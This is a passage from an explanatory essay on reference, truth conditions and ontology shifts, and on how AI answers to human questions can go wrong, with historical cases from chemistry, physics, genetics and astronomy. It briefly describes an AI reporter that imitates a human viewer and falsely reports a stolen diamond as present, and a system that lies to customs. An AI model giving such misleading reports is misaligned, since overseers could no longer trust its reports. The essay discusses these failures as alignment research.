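# Human questions and AI ontology shifts: reference, truth conditions and partial denotation

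## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People question AI systems in ordinary words, which carry assumptions about what the world contains. "How many objects are in the bag?" assumes that the bag contains separate, countable things. An AI system that has learned for itself how to predict the world need not share that assumption. It may use another description that works better, and then it is unclear what a correct answer would be, or whether there is exactly one. Philosophers of science have met a version of this problem where scientists revised a theory but kept its old words. The problem also arises in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, because people hope to supervise capable systems partly by asking them what is going on.

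The bag example comes from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the Alignment Forum. In it, a human thinks in terms of rigid objects, while the AI thinks in terms of small parts that can pass gradually from being separate to belonging to one whole. To fill in the details, suppose someone packs three blocks of wax and leaves the bag in a warm car. Two of the blocks soften where they touch and then harden into a single lump. The AI has no category for blocks or objects. It tracks thousands of small parts and how strongly each is attached to its neighbours, and uses this to predict what the bag weighs and what will fall out when someone tips it over.

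It could now answer "two", because the parts form two groups, and pulling on any part moves the rest of its group. It could also answer "three", because the parts went into the bag as three groups and nearly every part still has the same neighbours. Similarly, someone who finds two candles stuck together in a box of three will usually say that there are three candles and that two have stuck. Both answers are based on real features of the wax, and both ways of counting worked for every earlier bag, because the pieces in those bags stayed the same.

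Replacing "object" with a better noun does not settle the question about the wax, because "How many blocks?" has the same two answers. Philosophers use *sortal* for a noun that brings with it a way of counting, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, most of those who use the notion deny that "object" and "thing" qualify. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that the same thing on the table is one deck or fifty-two cards, so a person who counts needs to know what kind of thing to count. But context often supplies the kind, as in "How many coffees did Harry drink?" The philosopher David Wiggins had a case similar to the wax. The Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns the Pope has on his head, although "crown" works well for saying whether this crown is the one we saw yesterday.

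The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more radical example, which *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan 2016) reconstructs. In a world with three individuals, a logician who holds that any two things together make up a further thing will count seven objects rather than three (in general, 2ⁿ − 1 for n individuals). Putnam thought it made no sense to ask how many objects there really are before someone has fixed the scheme for counting. Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher, replies that no convention can bring such combined objects into existence. Someone who agrees with van Inwagen can still have trouble with the wax, because neither count of the wax needs combined objects of this kind. The wax is also harder in one respect, because Putnam's two counters can convert each other's totals by a formula, whereas the number of pieces that will fall out of the bag does not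 determine the number that went in.

### The terms

An *ontology* is the kinds of things, properties and relations that a theory or model uses to describe the world. The packer's ontology for the bag includes blocks, a container and the relation of being inside. A *world model* is what a person or AI system uses to represent the world and predict observations. For example, the packer's picture of the bag leads her to expect a thud when she drops it.

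An *ontology shift* is a change in the categories of a world model, and not only in the beliefs stated with them. If the packer learns that there is a fourth block, only her beliefs change. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* gives an example of an ontology shift in an imaginary AI. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so carbon atoms are among the basic elements of its model. Evidence of nuclei then raises a question that nobody could have framed before: does carbon-14 count as carbon, given that it bonds in the same way but has two extra neutrons? The article adds that a system would probably find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovered new physics, so a shift does not require a scientific revolution. Another LessWrong article uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens to an agent when its model of reality changes, as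 when a believer loses faith in God and old goals stop making sense. Such a change can also make old questions stop making sense.

Two ontologies can also fail to match without either having shifted, because the AI may never have had human categories. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) find it useful to imagine humans who think in terms of rigid bodies and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, but they doubt that the mismatch will be so clean. They worry more about "messy" cases, where the AI's way of dividing up the world is neither finer nor coarser than ours and might not look to us like a set of categories.

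*Denotation*, or reference, is the relation between a term and the thing, kind or quantity it stands for; "Socrates" denotes Socrates. *Truth conditions* are what the world must be like for a sentence, or a "yes" to a question, to be true. Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, shows how the two connect with the sentence "Socrates is wise", which is true if and only if the object that "Socrates" refers to is wise. A "yes" to "Are there three objects in the bag?" is true if and only if the bag holds three of whatever "object" denotes, so if the denotation is unsettled, the truth condition may be too. A *presupposition* is what must hold for a question to have a correct direct answer. "Which of the three objects is heaviest?" presupposes that there are three. The *overseer* is the person or institution that questions an AI system and acts on its answers, such as a customs officer who asks about the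 bag and then lets it through or opens it.

In the wax example, lumps that move together and blocks that went in together are both *candidates* for what "object" denotes. A *reading* of a question assigns one candidate to each of its terms, and a question is *determinate* if it gets the same answer on every reading. "Is the bag empty?" is determinate here because the answer is no on either reading, but "Are there more than two objects in it?" is not. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that a term whose use doesn't single out any one candidate *partially denotes* each of them. His example, summarised in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), was "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it.

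### How words get their reference

On one account, speakers fix what a word refers to through the descriptions they associate with it. If someone associates "Aristotle" with "the last great philosopher of antiquity", the name denotes whoever fits that description. This view comes from Frege and Bertrand Russell. Later versions tie a name loosely to a cluster of descriptions, so that it denotes whatever most of them pick out. Devitt explains that similar theories exist for general words such as "tiger" and "gold". A speaker might associate "object" with being solid, coming away in one piece and staying the same piece over time. In the wax, the lump comes away in one piece, but the blocks that went into it have the better claim to staying the same over time.

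The other account appeals to causal history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it, reference starts with a dubbing, typically when someone perceiving a thing names it. Other people pick up the name in conversation and pass it on, and each later use refers to whatever stands at the start of the chain. These later speakers borrow their reference, so they need not be able to describe the thing or say whom they got the name from. Saul Kripke and Putnam extended the idea to words for natural kinds, so that a person who cannot tell gold from fool's gold can still talk about gold. Nobody ever dubbed the first object, but children learn words like "block" from examples. Those examples were pieces that moved together and had also stayed together, so this history ties the word to both candidates.

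### Lying, ignorance, vagueness and ambiguity

Small changes to the bag produce four more familiar kinds of trouble. Suppose first that the wax never softened. The bag clearly contains three blocks, and the system's model represents all three, but the system answers "two" to get the bag past customs. The system is lying, and its answer to a clear question is false. With the softened wax, even a perfectly honest system would still have to work out what to tell the officer.

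Or suppose that the bag has a lead lining, so the system cannot scan it. It might assign a probability of 60 per cent to there being three blocks and 40 per cent to there being two, and opening the bag would show which is right. Looking would not help with the softened wax, because the system already knows where every part is and how it got there. Answering "three, with 60 per cent confidence" in that case would suggest that there is a fact still to be discovered, but there is none unless there is a hidden fact about what "object" denotes.

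Vagueness is closer. A vague word has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply; "bald" is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). If the bag holds broken biscuits, "object" becomes vague in this way, because there is no obvious size between a whole biscuit and a speck of dust at which a piece stops counting as an object. The difficulty there is where to draw a line on a single scale, size. With the wax, each candidate meaning gives an exact number, but the numbers differ. The border between the two problems is not sharp, though, since half-soft wax is a borderline case of moving together, and so one bag can present both. Some theories of vagueness treat a vague word as having many precise meanings at once, which brings them close to Field's proposal.

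Ordinary ambiguity arises when a zoologist who plays baseball packs a bag and someone asks how many bats are in it. "Bat" has two established senses, and the person asking can say at once which one she meant. The packer of the wax may have no such answer, because before the blocks stuck together she had no occasion to distinguish pieces that move together from pieces that went in together. Similarly, Putnam held, as Marvan relates it, that the two uses of "object" in the tiny world do not deserve separate dictionary entries. Nor is the word merely unspecific, the way "aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. A count of aunts includes both sorts, but nobody would add the two lumps to the three blocks and announce five objects. Once the packer hears about the lump, she can decide that she wants to know how many pieces will fall out. She is then asking a more exact question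 than before, rather than remembering what the old one meant.

### The question's conditions and the system's use of them

A system with an unfamiliar ontology raises two worries that are easily confused. The first is whether the truth conditions of a human question change. The second is whether the system evaluates the question by the right truth conditions, whatever they are.

A shift in the system's ontology does not by itself change what the customs officer's words mean. The officer is speaking English, and English speakers gave "object" whatever denotation it has. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think of bodies that persist. Suppose an overseer asks whether this is the same chair she sat on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it. Christiano and colleagues hold that the AI ought to say "yes", because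 being the same chair is the human's explanation of why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. The question keeps its truth condition although the system's model has no chairs in it. A new ontology can, however, reveal cases in which the old truth conditions never determined a single answer, as with the wax. The question's meaning could also change later if people adopted the new categories and began to use the word differently.

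The worry about the system arises even when the question is clear. In the main example of Christiano and colleagues, an AI guards a diamond, a camera films the room, and people train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is happening there. The reporter might turn out to be a *direct translator*, which puts the AI's information about the room into human categories, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is still there. That answer is wrong because it is based on what a viewer would believe, not because the meaning of "Is the diamond in the room?" has changed.

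Christiano and colleagues deliberately concentrate on this second kind of failure. They aim for what they call "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the human and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. They think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety, because by the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The earlier post that their report superseded, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, raises more concern about leaving out unclear cases. In its example, Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill. The post suggests that the system would do better to describe this nuance than to round it to "sick" or "not sick", though its author does not think safety depends on doing so. An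 overseer deciding whether Alice may visit a hospital ward has a practical reason to want the more detailed answer.

A good record on easy questions does little to rule out either failure. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people labelling the training examples make no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on all of them, so training need not favour the honest one. The same is true of the candidates if the training bags hold only blocks that have stayed apart. A system that counts what moves together and a system that counts what went in together will then get identical scores, and the overseer will see no difference between them until some wax melts.

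## What happened to questions when scientific terms changed

Several times, scientists have had a question that worked for decades until a discovery turned up cases nobody had in mind when they first asked it. This did not always make the question useless. Chemists still ask for the atomic weight of lead, but they now have to say which lead they mean. Physicists have stopped asking how much heat a body contains, although they can answer several closely related questions. Nobody asks how heavy the planet Vulcan is, because it turned out not to exist.

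### "What is the atomic weight of lead?"

An element's atomic weight is the average mass of its atoms, on a scale that gives an atom of carbon-12 a mass of exactly 12. Nineteenth-century chemists generally assumed that all atoms of an element weigh the same. On that assumption, every pure sample of lead should give the same atomic weight, and if two laboratories got different values, at least one had made a mistake or used impure lead.

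Research on radioactivity undermined that assumption. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy introduced the word *isotopes* for atoms that differ in mass but behave alike in chemical reactions. Uranium decays mainly into one isotope of lead and thorium into a heavier one, so lead from uranium ores should be unusually light. In 1914 Theodore Richards and Max Lembert at Harvard purified lead from several radioactive minerals and got atomic weights between about 206.4 and 206.9, compared with 207.15 for ordinary lead. The light lead had the same spectrum as ordinary lead, so an impurity was not a plausible explanation.

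Natural lead is a mixture of four isotopes, and a sample's atomic weight depends on the mix. To calculate it, a chemist multiplies the mass of each isotope by its share of the atoms and adds up the results. For a reference sample whose composition appears in CIAAW's *Lead*, the sum is

0.014 × 203.973 + 0.241 × 205.974 + 0.221 × 206.976 + 0.524 × 207.977 ≈ 207.2

CIAAW is the commission that sets standard atomic weights for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In 1961 it recommended 207.19 for lead because this represented the lead people were most likely to encounter in a laboratory. In 1969 it considered natural variation between 207.184 and 207.293 and changed the value to 207.2 ± 0.1. The commission now tries to cover all normal sources of an element, and since 2020 its standard atomic weight for lead has been an interval, [206.14, 207.94]. The interval is based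 on a review of more than 8,000 samples. Both extreme values come from specimens of monazite, a phosphate mineral, found in the same rock complex in north-western Scotland.

The interval is wide because specimens differ, not because measurements are imprecise. Chemists know the atomic weight of the lightest specimen to within 0.003, and they have known for over a century that specimens vary, as Meija notes in *Standard Atomic Weight of Lead Revised*. IUPAC's notation also allows for this variation. *Standard atomic weights of the elements 2021 (IUPAC Technical Report)* uses separate symbols for the standard atomic weight of an element E and for the atomic weight of E in a specific substance P, which is written A<sub>r</sub>(E, P).

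P is a *parameter*, which means that someone has to supply it before the question has a single answer. The old question left it out because nobody knew that it mattered. For people who still need one number, the commission recommends 207.2 ± 1.1, which it centres on common lead. Part of the change since 1961 is therefore in the policy about which lead the standard value should describe.

Less exact questions could be answered without the parameter. "Is the atomic weight of lead more than 206?" is determinate because the answer is yes for every normal sample, whereas the answer to "Is it more than 207?" depends on the sample. The whole interval is less than one per cent of the value, so it makes no practical difference to a roofer ordering lead sheet.

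### "Did these two events happen at the same time?"

For simultaneity, the missing parameter is a frame of reference, a system of positions and times in which a given observer is at rest. Before 1905, physicists assumed that whether two events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer. Under Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published that year, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time without any of them being wrong.

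Suppose lightning strikes at two places, A and B, 300 km apart, and that the strikes are simultaneous for someone standing on the ground. A spacecraft flies along the line from A towards B at 0.6c, six-tenths of the speed of light. To find the time between the strikes in the spacecraft's frame, a physicist uses the formula

Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here Δt, the time between the strikes in the ground frame, is zero, Δx is the distance between them in that frame, and v is the spacecraft's speed. Light takes about 1 millisecond to cover 300 km, so vΔx/c² is 0.6 milliseconds. At this speed γ is 1.25, and 1.25 × 0.6 gives 0.75 milliseconds. The minus sign means that the strike at B, ahead of the spacecraft, comes first. For a spacecraft flying the other way at the same speed, the strike at A comes first by the same amount.

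In the frame of an aircraft flying from A to B at 250 m/s, less than a millionth of the speed of light, γ is almost exactly 1 and the strikes are about 0.8 nanoseconds apart. Light travels about 25 centimetres in that time. Such differences matter to engineers who locate things by timing radio signals, but a passenger with a wristwatch could never notice this one. People asked the question for so long without seeing that it lacked a parameter because they were all moving slowly compared with light, so the answer was practically the same in all their frames.

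Some questions about whether two events happened at the same time have the same answer in every frame. If there is enough time between the events for light to travel from one to the other, their order is the same in every frame. For events 300 km apart, that takes about a millisecond. Suppose one power station fails two seconds after another 300 km away. The answer to "Did they fail at the same time?" is no in every frame. If the gap is only half a millisecond, the failures are simultaneous in some frame, so an answer has to specify the frame.

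Hendrik Lorentz, who had worked out much of the mathematics of the new physics before Einstein, still thought that one frame gives the true time, but that we can't find out which. If Lorentz was right, the old question has always had a single answer that nobody can ever learn. No experiment distinguishes his view from Einstein's, and most physicists saw no reason to keep a true time that made no difference to anything they could observe. On either view, anyone who wants a usable answer has to choose a frame.

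### "How much heat does this body contain?"

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought of heat as a weightless fluid, which Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues called *caloric*. In their theory, it flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. Asking how much heat a body contained was like asking how much water is in a sponge. Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace built a device that surrounded a warm body with ice, and measured the caloric leaving the body by weighing the meltwater. They could not measure the total because they could not cool a body until no caloric was left, but the theory implied that there was a total.

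Friction was a problem for the theory. In 1798 Count Rumford described boring a cannon with a blunt tool and getting heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery. A fluid stored in the metal should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to warm water by a given amount, and by about 1850 physicists had a replacement for caloric theory. A body has an *internal energy*, U, which can change in two ways:

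ΔU = Q + W

Q is heat, which now means energy that passes into the body because of a difference in temperature. W is work done on the body, for example by stirring it. Warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C takes about 42 kilojoules. A burner can supply all of this as heat, or a paddle can supply it all as work, and the water ends up in the same condition. That condition doesn't determine how much of the water's energy is heat, just as the level of a reservoir doesn't determine how much of its water arrived as rain.

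An engine shows the problem with saying that bodies "contain" heat. Suppose that in each cycle an ideal engine, one without friction or other waste, takes in 100 joules of heat from a boiler at 400 kelvin, does 30 joules of work, releases 70 joules of heat to a cooler at 280 kelvin, and returns to its starting condition. If bodies stored heat, the engine would gain 30 joules of it per cycle. After a thousand cycles it would contain 30,000 joules more heat than at the start, yet be in the same condition.

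The question has no answer as it stands, but several quantities each replaced caloric in part of its role. Internal energy is in the body, although physicists can give its amount only relative to a chosen reference state, and both heating and stirring change it. Entropy is also in the body. When heat flows into a body at a steady temperature without waste, the body's entropy rises by the heat divided by the temperature. In the example, 100/400 and 70/280 are both 0.25 joules per kelvin, so as much entropy leaves the engine as enters it. Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines in 1824, had assumed the same of caloric. But friction creates entropy, and caloric was supposed to be impossible to create. Lavoisier and Laplace's device measured a third quantity, Q, which is not in the body.

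Here the question has split into several questions about different quantities, and the person asking has to say which one she wants answered. A missing parameter is a different problem. Once a chemist knows the isotopes in a sample of lead, a formula gives the atomic weight, and another formula converts times between frames. No such formula converts internal energy into entropy, and the two have different units.

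People can often say easily what they want to know. Someone filling a hot-water bottle, for example, wants to know how much warmth she will get out of it. A litre of water gives off about 170 kilojoules as it cools from 60 °C to 20 °C, and a believer in caloric could have measured the same quantity by seeing how much ice it melted. The practical question stayed the same when the theory changed.

### "How many genes do humans have?"

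Before geneticists sequenced the human genome, they mostly took a gene to be a stretch of DNA with instructions for making a protein. In the 1980s, estimates of the number of human genes ranged from 50,000 to 100,000, according to *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala et al., 2023). The estimate was 30,000 to 40,000 when the first draft of the genome came out in 2001, and it has since fallen to just under 20,000. If only the estimate had changed, this would be a simple case of people learning the answer to a question that had one.

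But cells also copy a great deal of DNA into RNA that never serves as a template for a protein. Some of this RNA has important functions, such as regulating other genes, and biologists came to speak of genes for non-coding RNA as well. The count then depends heavily on what qualifies as a gene. GENCODE, one of the main catalogues of human genes, lists 78,733 in release 50 (June 2026). Of these, 19,442 are in its headline count of protein-coding genes, 35,885 are for long non-coding RNA and 7,608 are for small non-coding RNA. The total also includes 14,702 pseudogenes, which are defective copies of genes, and 19 entries labelled "artifact". Without the pseudogenes and artifacts, the total is about 64,000.

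Other catalogues give very different numbers. For long non-coding RNA alone, Amaral and colleagues found counts between 17,623 and 96,411 in late 2022. The database RNAcentral (2025) has 103,814 human genes for non-coding RNA of all kinds. Its curators start from 600,225 *transcripts*, the individual RNA copies that researchers have recorded, and use a machine-learning model to predict which ones belong to the same gene. The model was trained on genes sorted by hand, and it compares where the transcripts start, how far they overlap and what type of RNA they are. Adding GENCODE's protein-coding genes to RNAcentral's figure gives about 123,000 genes. According to Sandwalk's *How many lncRNA genes in the human genome?* (2025), most estimates for long non-coding RNA come without a definition of "gene", and many scientists seem to count any transcript they can detect.

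Amaral and colleagues have a stricter rule for non-coding RNA, and count a stretch of DNA as a gene only if its RNA has a discernible function in the cell or the organism. Nobody can yet give the total under that rule, because nobody knows what most of this RNA does. They also discuss a convention that treats all overlapping transcripts as one gene and requires a clear gap between neighbouring genes. This worked well until better sequencing found more and more transcripts that run from one gene into the next. Applied strictly, the convention could leave a single "super gene" on each of the 24 distinct human chromosomes, and the answer to how many genes humans have would be about 24. Amaral and colleagues call this clearly useless as an abstraction.

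Even the number of human protein-coding genes is not fully settled. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged three major catalogues and found 21,871 genes that at least one lists as coding for a protein. All three list 19,268 of these as coding and differ on the other 2,603. Some disputes are factual, such as whether a cell ever makes a protein from a particular stretch of DNA. Others arise because curators have different policies for two kinds of entry. Of the disputed entries, 669 are "readthrough" genes, whose transcripts all run across two neighbouring genes, and 429 are fragments that cells combine with others to make parts of the immune system. These two groups account for about two in five of the disagreements, and their status could remain disputed even if everyone knew exactly what the cell does.

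The question of how many genes humans have can therefore mean more than one thing, and the answers to its different versions are not fully known. "About 20,000" is still a good answer if the person asking means genes for proteins, as many people do. Whoever answers should state that the number covers only those genes, because someone interested in every working part of the genome may need a number several times as large.

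### "Is Pluto a planet?"

From Pluto's discovery in 1930 until the end of the century, textbooks answered yes to the question "Is Pluto a planet?" There was no official definition of "planet", and for a long time nobody needed one. Then astronomers found many other icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune where Pluto orbits. In 2005 they discovered Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto but about a quarter more massive. This made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

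On 24 August 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which names celestial bodies, voted in Prague on what counts as a planet. Under the definition it adopted, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU, 2006). Pluto meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it shares its region with many other bodies. The resolution making Pluto a "dwarf planet" passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. The IAU also decided that dwarf planets are not planets. A rival proposal to call the eight larger bodies "classical planets", which would have left room for other kinds of planet, got only 91 votes.

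People who agreed about Pluto's size, shape and orbit could still vote on opposite sides, because they disagreed about which of several similarities should matter. The vote settled the question by decision and required no new measurement of Pluto. Afterward, "no" was the correct answer to "Is Pluto a planet?" for anyone using "planet" as the IAU does, although Pluto had not changed. It is less clear whether a textbook that said "yes" in 1990 was mistaken, since the word did not yet require a body to have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

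A decision can also be challenged later. On 28 April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp of 'Make Pluto a Planet Again'", as Pearson (2026) reports in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*. *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish* (Wong, 2026) also discusses the hearing. Some planetary scientists agree with Isaacman. Paul Byrne, interviewed in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026), counts Pluto and the other dwarf planets as planets, though he accepts that the debate is partly about words. But the IAU sets the definition, and it had not changed it by the vote's twentieth anniversary in August 2026.

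The astronomer Mike Brown, who discovered several of these bodies, thinks the definition of a planet should still depend on where a body orbits. *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* argues that a definition based only on a body's own features would make the Moon a planet, since it is round, larger than Pluto, and once had volcanoes. By one count that Brown cites, the change would also add an asteroid, 17 moons of other planets, and between 10 and 200 objects in the Kuiper Belt, giving the solar system from nearly 40 to well over 200 planets. A supporter of the looser definition can accept that number, but Brown's objection rests on how people have used the word "planet" for 500 years. By that standard, the Moon is more clearly not a planet than Pluto is.

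The IAU's decision about Pluto also left other cases open. Its definition covers only objects that orbit the Sun, so it does not apply to the roughly 6,000 worlds that astronomers have found around other stars. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a separate working definition that the IAU adopted for those worlds in 2018. It also describes objects that fit neither definition well, such as planets that have escaped from their stars. The clearing test has critics too. The planetary scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu points out that asteroids share the orbits of both Earth and Jupiter, so neither planet has literally cleared its neighbourhood.

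### "How heavy is Vulcan?"

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The excess was about 38 seconds of arc per century by his calculation and 43 by later ones. Le Verrier suggested that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were pulling on it. He had good reason to trust this method, because in 1846 he had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin had found Neptune close to that spot.

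An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported seeing a small dark disc cross the face of the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Le Verrier even offered an answer to the question about its weight. From Lescarbault's description, he estimated a mass of about one-seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to explain Mercury's motion on its own. Astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan during eclipses, and a few thought they had found it. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, predicts the extra 43 seconds of arc without an additional planet.

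"How heavy is Vulcan?" presupposes that Vulcan exists, so it has no correct direct answer. "One-seventeenth of Mercury" is wrong, and "zero" is not much better, since it suggests a planet without mass. The helpful reply is that Vulcan does not exist. The person asking may also have wanted to know what makes Mercury's orbit turn. The presupposition of that question still holds, and the question now has an answer.

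No one could have told from the wording of "How heavy is Vulcan?" that Vulcan did not exist. "How heavy is Neptune?" has the same form, and Le Verrier inferred both planets by the same kind of reasoning, but Neptune exists and has about 17 times the mass of Earth. The terms "planet" and "heavy" were not at fault when the question about Vulcan failed in 1915. A question can lose its presupposition because one supposed thing does not exist, even though the category it was meant to belong to is unchanged.

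### Why some terms stayed in use

Some philosophers of science argue that scientists have often been careless about which of their objects to keep and which to eliminate, and that historians have been too ready to accept the results. They think it gives scientists too much credit to say that science simply kept the words for real things and dropped the words for unreal ones.

Lavoisier's list of elements contained both oxygen and caloric. He made serious mistakes about oxygen. He thought it made acids acidic, and named it accordingly, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also thought that oxygen gas was a compound of oxygen and caloric. Later chemists rejected both claims but kept the word. They could have done the same with caloric, or with phlogiston, the substance that Lavoisier's opponents thought burning bodies give off. In 1911 the physicist Hugh Callendar proposed treating caloric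 as what physicists now call entropy. If that usage had caught on, "How much caloric does this body contain?" would be an ordinary question today, with an answer in joules per kelvin.

The choice was not completely free. Chemists could collect oxygen in a jar, weigh it and pass it to a colleague, so they could keep calling the same gas "oxygen" while they changed their minds about it. There were no such samples of caloric, and each quantity that might have taken over its name lacked something that caloric was supposed to have. There was no candidate for the name "Vulcan", so no decision about words could have provided an answer to a question about Vulcan's mass. But where there is a reasonable candidate, what happens to an old question depends partly on what people later decide to call things. Knowing all the physics would not be enough to predict whether they would say that the question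 had split or that it had rested on a mistake.

### The outcomes compared

Cases like these are in the history books because they are striking, so they don't show how often a change of theory disturbs a question. Most everyday questions kept the same answers through all of these changes. A householder could have asked in either 1850 or 1950 whether a pipe was made of lead, whether two guests had arrived on the same day or whether the soup was hot. The people in the historical cases also had decades to sort out the new categories and could explain them to each other. Their experience is weak evidence about someone who has to act on an answer today with only the old categories to understand it.

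| Outcome | Question | What an answer needs now |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | "Is this pipe made of lead?" | Nothing new |
| Needs an added parameter | "What is the atomic weight of lead?" | The sample, or an interval that covers normal samples |
| Needs an added parameter | "Did these two events happen at the same time?" | A frame of reference, unless all frames agree |
| Splits | "How much heat does this body contain?" | A choice between internal energy, entropy and the heat given off in a particular process |
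| Splits | "How many genes do humans have?" | A definition of "gene" |
| Is settled by decision | "Is Pluto a planet?" | The IAU's definition, which makes the answer no |
| Loses its presupposition | "How heavy is Vulcan?" | A correction: there is no such planet |

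## Whether a word keeps its reference when the theory changes

A chemist in 1900 and a chemist today can both ask for the atomic weight of lead, and most people would assume that they are asking about the same metal. In the 1960s some philosophers of science argued that this sort of assumption is often false. If they were right, softened wax would be a minor worry, because an AI system with its own theory of the world might be talking about different things from us whenever it used our words. The argument goes like this:

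1. What a term refers to depends on the theory held by whoever uses it.
2. The AI system that answers a question holds a different theory from the person who asks it.
3. So the terms in the question refer to different things for the system and for the person.
4. So the question has no truth conditions that the two of them share.

### Kuhn's and Feyerabend's reasons

The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both defended versions of the first premise in 1962. One of Kuhn's examples was "mass". Textbooks often derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's as the low-speed case, but Kuhn replied that the resulting equations are still about Einstein's quantities. Newton's mass is always conserved, while Einstein's can be converted into energy, so Kuhn concluded that the word has different physical referents in the two theories. He took a similar view of "earth". For Copernicus's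 opponents, staying put was part of what the word meant, so Kuhn thought Copernicus had to change its meaning before it made sense to say that the earth moves.

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend argued that there can be no formal account of how one general theory reduces to another. His example was temperature. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In the later theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, it occasionally does, although the chance is minute for anything large enough to see. He inferred that the later theory has no concept that matches the old "temperature".

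Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, quotes the general argument behind this example. A theory's principles help give its terms their meanings, and a better theory usually contradicts some of those principles. Scientists then drop those principles, and the terms lose their old meanings. Feyerabend applied this argument even to simple reports such as "here is a table", which he thought might need reinterpreting after a change in some remote part of science.

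Without some limit, this argument would also imply that two neighbours can't discuss the weather, since no two people believe exactly the same things. Feyerabend accepted that small changes don't alter meanings. He pointed out that rubber bands come in different strengths and nobody needs a new concept for each. But Norton doubts that Feyerabend could consistently say this while holding that meanings come from theories.

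The third premise also doesn't follow from the first two. The winner of an election depends on the votes, but most individual votes could change without changing the winner. Similarly, reference could depend on theory and still survive a large change of theory.

### Pointing at samples

The first premise is false under the causal theory of reference, because what a word refers to depends on how its use began rather than on what its users believe. On this theory, Copernicus's opponents were talking about the ground under their feet, and they were wrong about whether it moves. People used "gold" for the element with atomic number 79 long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. A system with a strange theory of gold could pick up the word from us and refer to gold too.

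The theory works best for names of individual people and places. A general word also covers other things, and pointing at a sample doesn't settle which ones. If someone points at a furry animal and says "cat", the gesture alone doesn't show whether the word means cats, mammals or four-legged things. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to mean the animal *as* a cat. Norton argues that "temperature" is a harder case because nobody can point at a temperature. A teacher can point at a thermometer, but then has to explain what it measures, and that explanation is a piece of theory.

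According to Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, answer one complaint about the causal theory by accepting that whoever introduces a natural kind term must also have in mind some description of the kind it names. Hao also discusses a second complaint, that a purely causal theory makes reference too easy. If "phlogiston" simply named whatever causes combustion, it would name oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. Raatikainen lists five philosophers of science who welcomed the causal theory and ten who criticised it, some of whom prefer a mixture of causes and descriptions.

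On a mixed account, a weaker version of the first premise is still true. Some of a speaker's beliefs help determine what a word refers to, and the speaker can be wrong about the rest without changing what it refers to. Whether a system with a different theory refers to something else then depends on which of the speaker's beliefs it disagrees with and on what else the word could refer to.

### How close the nearest rival is

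Norton concentrates on the second of these. Suppose someone weighs a bag of coins to count them, and each coin weighs about 5 grams. The answer is ten whether the scale reads 49, 51 or 52 grams, because the number of coins must be whole. Norton calls a set of possible referents *sparse* when they are well separated, as the possible coin counts are, and *dense* when each has others arbitrarily close to it. Mathematical functions are dense. For example, y = x and y = sin x both pass through zero with a slope of 1 and are almost equal near that point, so a slightly wrong description of one function may be a correct description of another. A word can therefore keep its referent through a good deal of error if the possible referents are sparse, but a small error is enough to change it if they are dense.

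Norton uses this idea to answer Feyerabend about temperature. In both theories, two bodies have the same temperature if and only if neither changes when they come into thermal contact. The theories disagree about energy. In classical thermodynamics, a body in equilibrium at a given temperature has a fixed energy. In statistical physics its energy fluctuates, and the probability of finding it in a particular state with energy E is proportional to

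e<sup>−E/kT</sup>

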